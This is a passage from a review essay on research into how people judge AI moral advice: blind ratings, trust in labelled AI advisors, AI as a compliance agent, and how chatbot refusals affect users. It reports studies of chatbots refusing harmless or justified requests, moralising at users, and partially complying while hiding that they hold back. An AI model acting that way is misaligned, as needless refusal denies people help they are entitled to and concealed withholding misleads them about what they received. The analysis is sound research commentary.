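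Aharoni and colleagues anticipated the objection about length. They left the difference in place because chatbots rarely have to hit a word count in ordinary use, and cutting the answers further might have made them untypical. They also argue that style and content are hard to separate in principle, because readers use word choice to work out what a text means and so how good it is. Both points are fair in a study of whether people will like what chatbots write, but they don't help establish whether the moral reasoning was better.

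Researchers could separate style from content by rewriting an argument in plainer prose and asking people to rate it again. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) tried something close to this in *A moral Turing test*. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from davinci-002 and davinci-003, two early models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. The scenarios included personal dilemmas, where the reader would have to harm someone directly, as in the footbridge case; impersonal dilemmas, like the switch case; and everyday choices with no moral stakes. Another 153 people then said whether they agreed with each judgment and its justification.

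Participants agreed more with the humans about everyday choices (d = 0.58), more with the models about personal dilemmas (d = 0.49), and about equally with both on impersonal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to imitate human examples, making them shorter and adding typing errors. A new group of 77 people showed no preference for the rewritten answers on personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable people find a moral judgment.

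This supports the style explanation less than it first appears to. Davinci-003 had produced most of the models' lead on personal dilemmas (d = 0.67), but the rewritten answers came from davinci-002, which had no detectable lead to begin with (d = 0.31), so there was little for the rewriting to remove. In the original answers, length, typing errors and the use of "I" did not predict whether people agreed, though they did predict whether readers thought a human had written the answer. Davinci-003 also had recognisable habits, such as repeating the word "appropriate" from the question, as it did when explaining why it was not appropriate to abandon a man at the roadside to save a car's leather upholstery.

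Words that conveyed a moral position were more closely related to agreement. Garcia and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from an answer's words whether readers would endorse it. "Lives", "save" and "deaths", which often appear in cost-benefit arguments for sacrificing someone, predicted disagreement. "Murder", which often appeared in answers that stated a rule against killing innocent people, predicted agreement. These words reflect both an answer's style and its moral position, so a reader who rejects an answer full of "lives" and "deaths" may be rejecting the conclusion that one person should die for five.

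Christian Terwiesch, one of the Wharton researchers behind the other comparison with Appiah, doubts that the appeal of the advice can easily be separated from its delivery. He points out in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. But participants in the Wharton pilot slightly preferred GPT-4's advice even when it imitated Appiah, so a difference between their usual styles can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 may still have written more smoothly in Appiah's style than Appiah did.

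The available evidence suggests that style contributes to the ratings, but nobody has measured the size of its effect well. Length is the most obvious stylistic explanation but has the least direct support. Moral language has more direct support, but it is also the hardest feature to call superficial.

### From high ratings to moral expertise

Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of large language models is "way better" than an average person's, because they have taken in far more books and social experience than anyone could. Dillion and colleagues wrote in their preprint that such models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The main evidence for that claim is readers' ratings, which several things other than expertise could raise.

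Undergraduates and paid survey participants may be weak competition for a chatbot, because they have little reason to do their best writing for a study. Aharoni and colleagues partly met this objection by selecting the best student answers, but a comparison with professional columnists meets it better. *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) took 50 questions from ten well-known columns and showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, more complete and more empathetic. The result on empathy is surprising because Aharoni and colleagues' participants had seen no difference in compassion between GPT-4 and the students. The task may explain the difference, since a reply to someone with a problem leaves more room for sympathy than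 a paragraph on why armed robbery is wrong.

Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data extended past the publication dates of some of the columns that Dillion and colleagues used to compare it with Appiah, so the data may have included his answers. If so, some of the model's advice could owe its quality to him. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using only columns published after GPT-4's release.

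Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, finds it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's. He told Scientific American that ethical dilemmas usually have no straightforward right or wrong answer, and that a quick reader may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah considered long and earnestly.

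This is a strong objection to the claim that the models are experts, but it does not apply to the claim in Dillion and colleagues' published title, that people see them as experts. It also does not settle who should rate the advice. Other philosophers would read more carefully, but they might mark Appiah down because they disagree with him about the cases. The Wharton panel of academics and clergy was too small to show whether expert raters would favour Appiah. If hasty reading makes the ratings unreliable, they are also poor evidence that Appiah's advice was better.

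Marcus's worry goes further because readers tend to favour verdicts they already share. A model that has learned the most common opinions can score well by repeating them, while an ethicist sometimes has to tell people what they don't want to hear. The participants in the Aharoni and Dillion studies were all Americans. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that readers elsewhere may react differently, and cite earlier findings that language models match the moral views of non-Western populations less well. Aharoni and colleagues also note that their students came from a Western population and that GPT-4's training data may over-represent Western political ideologies. Part of the models' advantage could therefore come from how well their training text fits American readers.

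The experiments also tested single answers. Aharoni and colleagues defend this by noting that many people use a chatbot like a search engine, asking once and leaving. But one answer per question is a small sample of how a model judges, and Krügel and colleagues had found that rewording a question could reverse ChatGPT's verdict. Single answers also don't reflect how Anna would use an adviser. She could object that Ruth had done the same to her last year, and a good adviser would then ask about it, change its mind, or explain why it made no difference. Participants read finished replies to a stranger's problem, so they could not raise objections and see how the adviser responded.

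Aharoni and colleagues argue that GPT-4's high ratings do not show that it has moral intelligence. GPT-4 could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but so can criminal psychopaths, who according to an old description "know the words but not the music". The researchers also suggest that the model may have been producing what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning persuasive talk without regard for whether it is true. They worry that people may act on bad advice because it reads well.

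The participants seem to have been more cautious about AI than their ratings suggest. They preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of the ten qualities, but when asked at the end of the survey how willing they would be to consider asking an AI for moral advice, their average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

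## 2023 to 2026: what changes when readers know or suspect that the author is an AI

People rate AI moral writing highly but are reluctant to consult an AI, which suggests that the author matters as well as the text. To measure how much the author matters, researchers have to change what readers believe about the author while keeping the text the same.

### The same advice from a human and from an AI

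*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with a total of 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. In the first two studies, one group read about human experts who draw on long training to advise people on moral dilemmas, and the other read about artificial moral advisors that draw on the latest machine learning. Participants then considered a dilemma and said what they thought should be done before seeing the advisor's recommendation.

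Each person in Study 1 judged two dilemmas. In one, killing somebody was the means of saving others, as when a man smothers a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding with him. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one person. Advisors gave a single sentence of advice, either favouring the sacrifice by appealing to the greater good or opposing it by saying that killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences. Human and AI advisors used the same words.

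Participants trusted the AI advisors less than human advisors, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and would have blamed someone more for following an AI's advice. The results were the same in Study 2, which had 1,030 new participants. The gap in trust was modest, at roughly 0.3 standard deviations in Study 2, and participants tended to rate even the AI advisors above the midpoint of the scale. Participants' agreement with the advice predicted their trust better than whether the advisor was a human or an AI.

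Agreement also counted for less when the advisor was an AI. Myers and Everett asked participants whether they expected to agree with the advisor on a different moral problem. The more participants had agreed with a human advisor, the more they expected to agree next time. With an AI advisor, this link was missing or reversed. The evidence was weak in Study 1 (p = 0.031) and much stronger in Study 2. If Anna accepts a chatbot's verdict that she owed Ruth a word beforehand, she may still be less confident of agreeing with its next verdict than if a friend had told her the same thing.

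### Advice to sacrifice one for many

The paper's full title adds that people "distrust utilitarian moral advisors", and this distrust applied to human and AI advisors alike. In Study 1, participants trusted an advisor less for recommending the sacrifice when the killing was a means, and more when the death was a side effect. This partly reflects their own opinions, since 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas and 42% in the others. After adjusting for agreement with the advisor, Myers and Everett found that participants trusted utilitarian advisors slightly less in both kinds of dilemma.

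Utilitarianism also requires people to give strangers' interests the same weight as those of family and friends, so Study 2 included dilemmas about this that involved no killing. In one, Janet has to choose between a week of volunteering to build houses and a week with her lonely, housebound mother. In another, Simon can give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants again trusted the utilitarian advisors less, but only because they disagreed with the advice, and the difference vanished after adjusting for agreement. When the advice was to kill, some distrust remained after the adjustment, and it was larger for human advisors than for AI.

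Expectations may explain why participants penalized the AI less for utilitarian advice. They were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. Recommending that someone smother a baby may seem to reveal something about a person's character, but people already expect such advice from a machine. Myers and Everett suggest that AI advisors could therefore be useful for raising options that a human would be embarrassed to mention. The smaller penalty for AI appeared in one study, with p = 0.019, which is weak support for that suggestion.

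The last two studies tested the expectation more directly by removing the labels. The larger one showed 377 people how four advisors answered three versions of a dilemma. In the original, a masked man has planted a bomb in an office and will cancel the explosion, saving five people, if James kills a colleague chosen at random. Another version replaces James with Julie, and the third raises the number saved to about a thousand. One advisor always said yes and another always said no. A third said yes only when the killing would save about a thousand people, and a fourth said yes only when the killer would be Julie.

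Participants most trusted the advisor who always said no and least trusted the one swayed by Julie's sex. They then learned that at least one advisor was an AI. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the advisor who always said yes as the likeliest AI, and 38.2% picked the one who always said no as the likeliest human, where random guessing would give 25%. In the smaller study, which had no advisor who always said yes, people most often took the erratic advisor for the AI. People seem to picture a moral machine first as a strict calculator and second as a malfunctioning one.

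Myers and Everett had predicted that participants would most trust the advisor that responded to the number of lives at stake. Instead, participants preferred advisors that kept the same answer, even where many moral philosophers would defend changing it. They may have been right if they wanted to predict an advisor's next answer, but an advisor that never changes its answer will sometimes be wrong.

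### Before and after reading the advice

A single sentence gives readers little to judge except who said it. Meincke and colleagues instead used whole replies to dilemmas from the advice column The Ethicist. Their pilot didn't tell raters who wrote each reply. The raters were 18 ethics experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics), 69 MBA students and 100 online participants. Among those who compared replies side by side, the online participants chose GPT-4's in 59.6% of cases and the MBA students in 51.3%. Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant.

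The main study divided 642 other online participants into three groups. Each person considered five of the same 20 dilemmas.

| Group | What they saw | Question | Choices in favour of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading (219 people) | The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT? | 72.6% |
| With labels (211 people) | Both replies, with their true authors | Which piece of advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.2% |
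| Without labels (212 people) | Both replies | The same | 46.3% |

These are percentages of choices, although the paper's abstract and the Wharton School's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, both present the first as a percentage of participants. The 219 people in the first group made about 1,095 choices, and the same person could want a human's view on infidelity but be happy with ChatGPT's on beach etiquette. So the 72.6% doesn't mean that almost three-quarters of people reject moral advice from AI.

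The abstract also treats all three figures as levels of algorithm aversion, but the last one, 46.3%, can't be, because those readers didn't know which reply came from a machine. It is a baseline for how often readers preferred the columnist's reply based on the text alone. The 53.2% isn't evidence of aversion by itself either, since an unbiased reader could prefer the columnist's replies slightly more often than not. The evidence of aversion is the 6.9-point difference between the two figures.

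The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is harder to interpret. Knowledge at Wharton concludes that people trust AI's guidance more as they are exposed to it more, but the study compared different groups of people, who saw the replies only once. No one answered both before and after reading. The change of question may matter too. Terwiesch told the magazine that people look for somebody "who has suffered, who has loved, who has experienced life". That wish can affect the choice of an adviser more than the choice between two texts.

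Even so, the preferences people form before reading anything rest partly on a guess about quality. People who read both replies, with the authors' names shown, split almost evenly. But on four of the 20 dilemmas, including whether to move unattended beach gear and whether to pay admission to a Confederate historical site, people chose the AI less often after reading than before. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these dilemmas were less emotional than the others, and that the columnist gave clear instructions on them while GPT-4 stayed abstract.

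Participants who saw the replies also rated each one from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Reply | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| The columnist's | 5.18 | 4.94 |

The labels raised the columnist's rating by 0.24 and lowered GPT-4's by 0.15, though the drop is small enough to be due to chance. So part of what looks like aversion to machines may be extra credit for a named human expert. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research on persuasive writing, such as advertisements, that found a similar pattern. Telling readers who wrote each piece narrowed the gap between human and AI work without lowering the AI's ratings.

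It is debatable whether readers are wrong to respond to the label. The advice is word for word the same with or without it, so the label should not make the advice less useful. But a human adviser can be held to account, and a reader may reasonably want that from someone who tells them how to treat a friend. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people weigh the arguments before learning who wrote them, though they concede that this raises questions of manipulation.

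### When readers have to guess

Outside experiments, people often have to guess whether an AI wrote what they are reading, and Garcia and colleagues tested how accurately they do so. They told participants that AI had written some of the answers, and paid them five cents for each author they identified correctly. Participants were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% when they came from davinci-003, a newer and better model. With the rewritten versions of davinci-002's answers, accuracy on the personal dilemmas fell below 60%, which was still better than chance.

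The researchers compared agreement with the answers first by who had written them and then by who the participant thought had written them.

| Type of scenario | Higher agreement, by true author | Higher agreement, by believed author |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice with no moral stakes | Human (d = 0.58) | Human (d = 0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemma | No detectable difference (d = 0.19) | Human (d = 0.31) |
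| Personal dilemma | AI (d = 0.49) | Human (d = 0.50) |

On personal dilemmas, the two comparisons point in opposite directions. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose participants read 100 answers by an AI and 100 by humans, and correctly identify who wrote 70 of each. The table shows how many answers they agree with.

| True author | Guessed "human" | Guessed "AI" | All answers |
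|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 27 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 69 of 100 |
| Human | 49 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 61 of 100 |
| Both | 76 of 100 | 54 of 100 | |

Agreement is 8 points higher for the AI's answers than for human answers, but 22 points higher for answers participants believe are human than for those they believe are the AI's. Both results hold because participants often guess wrong, and the AI answers they mistake for human ones are popular. The 8-point lead understates how good the AI's answers are. When participants believe an answer is human, agreement is 90% if the AI wrote it and 70% if a human did. When they believe it is the AI's, the figures are 60% and 40%. The AI's lead is 20 points for either guess, but it shrinks to 8 overall because participants recognise most of the AI's answers and agree with them less.

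In the real data on personal dilemmas, people preferred answers they believed to be human in the davinci-002 experiment (d = 0.84) but not in the davinci-003 experiment (d = 0.11). They clearly preferred answers that really came from an AI only with davinci-003. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people like the AI's moral reasoning but do not credit the AI as its author. The pooled results fit this conclusion, but neither experiment clearly shows both parts of it. The invented example suggests a possible reason. When a model writes popular answers and readers recognise most of them as AI, the answers guessed to be AI include many popular ones, which can hide a penalty for seeming to be a machine.

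The penalty has more than one possible explanation, because participants reported their own beliefs about the author instead of being assigned them at random. Garcia and colleagues favour the explanation that merely sorting authors into "us" and "them" makes people prefer "us". But the dislike could also come first, leading people to conclude that no human would have written the answer.

A third possibility is that something in the text affects both whether readers agree with an answer and whether they think an AI wrote it. Cost-benefit language, which predicted disagreement, was also associated with guesses of "AI" in the rewritten answers. Myers and Everett's participants similarly picked the unwavering utilitarian as the machine. Utilitarian reasoning is an unreliable sign of AI authorship, since the models in this experiment were no more utilitarian than the humans who answered the same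 scenarios, and davinci-003 was less so on personal dilemmas. If this explanation is right, readers could have disagreed with the same answers without considering who wrote them.

The researchers did not preregister the study, and they warn that texts from the GPT-3.5 family may not represent later models. They expect people's preference for answers they believe are human to last longest, because it depends more on how people divide the world into groups than on how any model writes. Nobody has yet tested that prediction with current models.

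### Why the designs disagree

A reader's opinion of moral advice depends on both the text and what the reader believes about its author. Source-blind experiments such as Aharoni and colleagues' hide the author, so readers judge the AI's advice only by its text. Myers and Everett gave both advisors the same sentence, so only the label differed. The blind ratings and the distrust are therefore compatible, because an AI can write the better answer and still lose credit for being an AI.

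When different texts carry true labels, both the texts and the labels affect people's judgments, and the result depends on which effect is larger. GPT-4's lead over a professional columnist was small enough for the labels to reverse. In Maier and colleagues' study, where the competitors were other paid participants, people trusted ChatGPT far more even with true labels. The choice of human competitor can therefore strongly influence whether an experiment finds that people are averse to AI advice or prefer it.

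The AI label had a similar effect in the two experiments that isolate it, changing trust by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in Myers and Everett's Study 2 and rated usefulness by 0.25 in Meincke and colleagues' comparison. The measures differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both results suggest the label has a fairly small effect once people have something to read. It may affect what people think of the advisor more than what they do with the advice, as it did in Krügel and colleagues' footbridge experiment.

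Anna is most like the group with labels, since she knows she is talking to a chatbot and can read what it says. But she also had to decide to open the chatbot, a decision like the one the first group made before reading anything. People who share the first group's preference for a human may never see the advice that would have changed their minds.

### Enforcing rules and making them

People object to AIs doing some moral tasks more than others. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding what is right from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that others have already set. For example, an AI that checks factories against a ban on forced labour does not have to decide whether forced labour is wrong.

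In their first four studies, participants read about a company that had put either a self-learning AI system called Evalu8 or a human executive in charge of its ethical standards. The companies sold running shoes, milk, T-shirts or banking services. Participants were more willing to buy from the company that used the AI. The effect ranged from small (d = 0.26 for shoes in Study 1) to fairly large (d = 0.73 for the bank, where the score also included how appropriate the agent's actions seemed).

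Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI has no ulterior motives because it does not want money or status. In the bank study, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives 3.02 out of 7 and the human's 4.36, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the AI's advantage. However, the scenarios told participants that the company paid its executives according to profit, which gave the human inspector a reason to overlook problems. The AI might have no advantage over an independent auditor.

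Study 4 was meant to test whether suspicion about motives explained the AI's advantage. Some participants read that the agent, whether AI or human, had previously put financial gains ahead of ethical guidelines. If both had seemed equally suspect, the explanation predicted that the advantage would disappear. It stayed about the same size, at 0.30 points compared with 0.32, and neither difference was clearly distinguishable from chance on its own. The test was inconclusive because participants still suspected the human more than the AI, which Nyilasy and colleagues see as a sign of a deep-seated belief about human self-interest.

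People readily gave up some of their trust in the AI, though. Among those who read about its record, its rating for ulterior motives rose from 2.89 to 4.84, and willingness to buy fell from 4.85 to 3.49. People seem to assume that machines have no motives until they hear otherwise. That assumption also leaves out the profit motive of the company that chooses and instructs the machine.

Study 5 (302 people, preregistered) compared the two roles directly. In the scenario, a clothing company wanted to avoid forced labour and pay its workers fairly. For one group, the company had already adopted outside rules and needed someone to apply them, while for the other it had no rules yet and needed someone to define them. Participants used a slider to show whether a human called Everett or the AI would lead to more ethical outcomes, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), with 50 meaning no preference.

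People were more open to an AI applying rules (average 46.9) than making them (34.5; d = 0.34). Given the spread of answers, 46.9 is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so on average people did not prefer the AI to a human even for applying rules. This result is weaker than the abstract's claim that consumers evaluate AI more positively than humans in compliance roles. The AI's advantage may have disappeared because Study 5 replaced the executive with Everett and described the temptation to cheat as the company's.

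When participants explained their answers, 35% of those who considered an AI applying rules mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered an AI making rules. Another explanation was that moral situations need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex, which 33% of the first group and 52% of the second mentioned. Advice falls somewhere between applying rules and making them. A chatbot that tells Anna what her own principles imply, like Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, is close to a compliance officer, but one that tells her which principles to hold is not.

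### What makes a chatbot seem moral

Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, studied which impressions of a chatbot are associated with the belief that it can handle moral questions. They surveyed 758 people, mostly university students in Malaysia, of whom 54% already used chatbots for personal advice. Respondents imagined asking a system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about dilemmas young adults face, including sexual consent, abortion and conflicts between religious belief and personal choice, then rated chatbots on several qualities.

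The survey separates two parts of moral agency. Perceived agency is the impression that a system acts independently and has its own intentions, and perceived morality is the impression that it can tell right from wrong. Respondents who saw more agency in chatbots also tended to see more morality in them (standardised coefficient of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a very strong one).

Respondents who found chatbots more lifelike (0.33) or more human (0.15) saw more agency in them, and these impressions had no detectable link with perceived morality except through agency. Likeability (0.21) and intelligence (0.20) were linked with perceived morality directly and had no detectable link with agency. A chatbot that seems pleasant and clever can therefore seem morally capable even to people who don't think it has a will of its own. The survey can't show that pleasantness causes this impression,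 because people who already think well of chatbots may rate them highly on everything.

Bigman and Gray had found that people's objections to machines making moral decisions were associated with a belief that machines lack a full mind. The Malaysian survey suggests that AI advisors can avoid that objection, although it measured a general impression and didn't show respondents any advice. In the same survey, Liew and colleagues had to drop two of their five questions on human likeness, which asked whether chatbots communicate in a human manner and whether they do so smoothly, because the answers didn't fit with the rest. They think students may now see fluent conversation as a basic function of the software rather than a sign that it resembles a person.

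## 2024 to 2026: how refusals affect trust

In nearly all experiments so far, participants judged an answer. Chatbots also decline to answer, which is one of the responses Krügel and colleagues recommend for questions like the footbridge dilemma. A user could take a refusal as modesty, evasion or an accusation, and each reading might affect trust differently.

In two early controlled studies, reported in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) had participants rate four ways of denying a request. One study covered requests the model could not technically fulfil, and the other covered requests its policies restricted. The baseline denial was brief and gave no reason, while the others were factual, diverting or opinionated. Participants found the baseline more frustrating than the others and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated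 the diverting denial.

None of these ratings measures trust. Someone can be annoyed by a refusal and still think the chatbot is honest about its limits.

### Five answers to one request

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted three response strategies from that study and added two, ranging in all from a flat refusal to a complete answer. One request in their experiment was "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" The table gives an invented answer for each strategy.

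| Strategy | What the chatbot does | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines briefly | I can't help with that. |
| Refusal with explanation | Declines and gives the reason | I can't help with that, because recovering messages could expose someone's private conversations. |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | I can't go into recovering messages, but I can explain how to set up backups so that you don't lose any in future. |
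| Partial compliance | Seems to cooperate but stays vague, without mentioning that it is holding anything back | Deleted messages sometimes survive on a phone or in a backup. Whether you can get them back depends on the phone, its settings and how much time has passed. |
| Full compliance | Answers completely | Look in the messaging app's "recently deleted" folder. If they aren't there, find a backup from before the deletion and restore it, but save anything newer first. |

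The 480 participants, all in the United States, each used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They made two requests to each chatbot, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive that the researchers had assigned. For the phone request, the harmless motive was to recover a relative's family photos and messages, and the malicious one was to expose someone else's conversations. Nothing in the request itself revealed the motive.

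For one group, the chatbots fully answered the harmless requests and refused the malicious ones, and for the other group they did the reverse. Each participant saw each kind of refusal, including partial compliance, once. The experiment produced 3,840 rated answers.

Participants rated each answer on ten questions, using a scale from 1 to 7. None of the questions was directly about trust. The closest were about how transparent the chatbot seemed and how likely participants would be to keep using it. The averages below come from Zheng and colleagues' regression coefficients.

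| Strategy | Helpful | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Would use again | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.30 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

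A direct refusal lowered people's intention to use the chatbot again by three points on a scale with a range of six. Giving a reason made the chatbot seem about 1.5 points more transparent but reduced frustration by only half a point. People apparently credit a chatbot for explaining itself but still mind not getting what they asked for.

### Why vague answers did well

Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did on every measure in the table. Zheng and colleagues compare it to the tactful vagueness people use when a plain no would strain a relationship. A simpler explanation is that many participants didn't notice a refusal. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, participants rated partial compliance only 1.34 points below a full answer and a direct refusal 4.18 points below.

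The transparency ratings are hard to take at face value. Participants rated partial compliance at least as transparent as a refusal with an explanation (4.41 against 4.25), even though a chatbot that refuses with an explanation openly tells the user it is withholding something, while one that partially complies conceals this. Participants were rating how open the answer seemed, and a vague answer can seem open to someone who doesn't know what it left out.

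They also saw only one reply to each request. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has more chances to recognise the pattern, and might then trust its ordinary answers less. One long-term user in a study of mental-health conversations, discussed below, said this happened to her.

Chatbots rarely used partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from nine models and found it less often than other kinds of refusal. They also tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give more high-scoring ones. The reward models often ranked partial compliance as the worst way to refuse.

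### How much the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues conclude that users' motives had a negligible effect. The type of answer explained 21.9% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and the motive explained 0.04%. But this design would produce a tiny figure for motive even if participants cared about it. Chatbots refused the malicious requests in one group and answered them in the other. If a bad motive makes a refusal seem more appropriate and a full answer less appropriate, these effects largely cancel out in the average.

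The paper's more detailed regression suggests that this happened. Adding up its coefficients gives the average rating for each combination of motive and answer. Participants rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when their motive was malicious than when it was harmless. The difference was 0.6 points for a refusal with an explanation and 0.3 for redirection. They rated partial compliance 0.2 points less appropriate when their motive was malicious, and full compliance 0.3 points less.

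Zheng and colleagues interpret the same regression differently, reporting from individual coefficients that people with malicious motives reacted worse to being refused than people with harmless ones. But in their design, the motive and the type of answer together determine whether the chatbot treated the person correctly. A regression with a term for each of the three can't separate their effects, so only sums of the coefficients are meaningful. Based on those sums, participants with malicious motives were about half a point less frustrated by a direct refusal.

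The user's motive still mattered much less than whether the chatbot answered. Even participants given a malicious motive rated a full answer more appropriate than any refusal. But the requests were for things like how vaccines work or the benefits of a balanced diet, and the researchers had checked that no answer contained anything harmful. A chatbot has little reason to refuse such requests, whatever the user's motive, so the experiment mostly tested needless refusals. It probably overstates how much people would resent a refusal to help with something plainly dangerous. The participants were also playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in it.

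### What a refusal implies about the user

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that a refusal can itself express a moral judgment. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy for describing that judgment, based on research into how people refuse one another. They start from the idea of face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. Refusing someone threatens their face, so people usually soften a refusal with an apology, a hedge or an excuse.

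The reason a model gives for refusing also suggests who is responsible for the refusal. The table shows how often 16 models gave each kind of reason, with an invented example of each as a reply to Anna asking whether she had wronged Ruth.

| Reason given | Share of refusals | Where it puts the responsibility | Invented reply to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | Unclear | I can't help with that. |
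| Inability | 1% | The chatbot | I don't know how Ruth felt, so I can't judge this. |
| Policy | 6% | The rules the chatbot works under | My guidelines don't allow me to judge personal disputes. |
| Ethics | 70% | The user | I won't help you justify shutting out a friend. |

The last reply accuses Anna of looking for an excuse, when she may have asked because she felt guilty. It also comes close to giving her a verdict, without any argument about the weekend that she could dispute.

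Li and colleagues gave each model 200 harmful requests and used another model, GPT-5.5, to classify the 3,200 responses. Its labels for the reasons for refusal matched those of human coders in 94% of a validation sample. About 90% of the refusals stated outright that the model would not do the task, and none of the models hedged. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0% to 4% by early 2026.

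Zappavigna (2025), in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, found that chatbot refusals tend to moralise even when they open with an apology, so the apologies may not have helped much. Expressions of concern can also imply an accusation. When one user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional for thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such replies treat the request as a symptom, which can be as judgmental as open criticism. When the models refused requests about suicide and self-harm, they presented the request or its intent as wrong about 40% of the time, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

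The 70% figure reflects the choice of requests as well as how the models tend to refuse. A request for instructions on paralysing a person with a knife gives a model good reason to mention ethics, whereas models might more often refuse questions like Anna's by citing inability or policy. Li and colleagues also studied only what the models wrote, and acknowledge that they did not test whether any style of refusal affects trust or makes people feel ashamed.

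Zheng and colleagues' experiment gives moralising refusals some support, at least compared with unexplained ones. Participants found explained refusals less frustrating, less disturbing and more appropriate than unexplained ones, and the explanation could be that the information might enable harm. But participants were given a character's motives, and an accusation against a character is easier to dismiss than one against yourself. A fairer test would refuse people's own real requests and vary only whether the reason blames them, the chatbot or its rules.

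### Refusing to help break an unjust rule

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models notice when a user is right to want to get round a rule. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help in doing so. In most of them, the rule was unjust or absurd, had no legitimate authority behind it, was unfairly applied or deserved an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. The remaining requests were controls in which the rule was fair. An automated check kept only requests where a reasonable person would immediately see the injustice.

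Across 18 model versions from seven families, models gave usable help with 24.6% of requests about bad rules and 4.2% of requests about fair ones. Pattison and colleagues describe the other 75.4% of the requests about bad rules as refused, but this includes replies that offered sympathy, general information or legal alternatives. By Zheng and colleagues' definitions, many of these replies would be redirections, and some might be partial compliance. The models differed widely. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests about bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules, so it was mainly more permissive in general.

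Some refusals had another possible justification, because helping would have required dangerous knowledge, for example about security systems. But the models refused 59.6% of the requests that raised no such concern.

In 57.5% of cases with a bad rule, the model discussed whether the rule should be obeyed, and it often refused anyway. The true figure may be lower, because the model that classified the replies found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Pattison and colleagues interpret the refusals as a sign that the models' moral reasoning does not determine whether they refuse. That may be so, but people can consider a law unjust and still be unwilling to help others break it. A model also has reason to be cautious because it has only the user's side of the story. The researchers wrote their requests so that the facts were clear, but a real landlord might dispute those facts.

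The study had no human participants, so it can't show how such replies affect trust. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the policy is unfair but won't help her get round it, she might find the chatbot honest or hypocritical. If it refuses without mentioning the unfairness, she could reasonably conclude that it sides with the landlord.

### Refusals in mental-health conversations

People who turn to a chatbot for support have more at stake than study participants who rate a prepared answer. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Their definition of support included relationship advice as well as something like psychotherapy.

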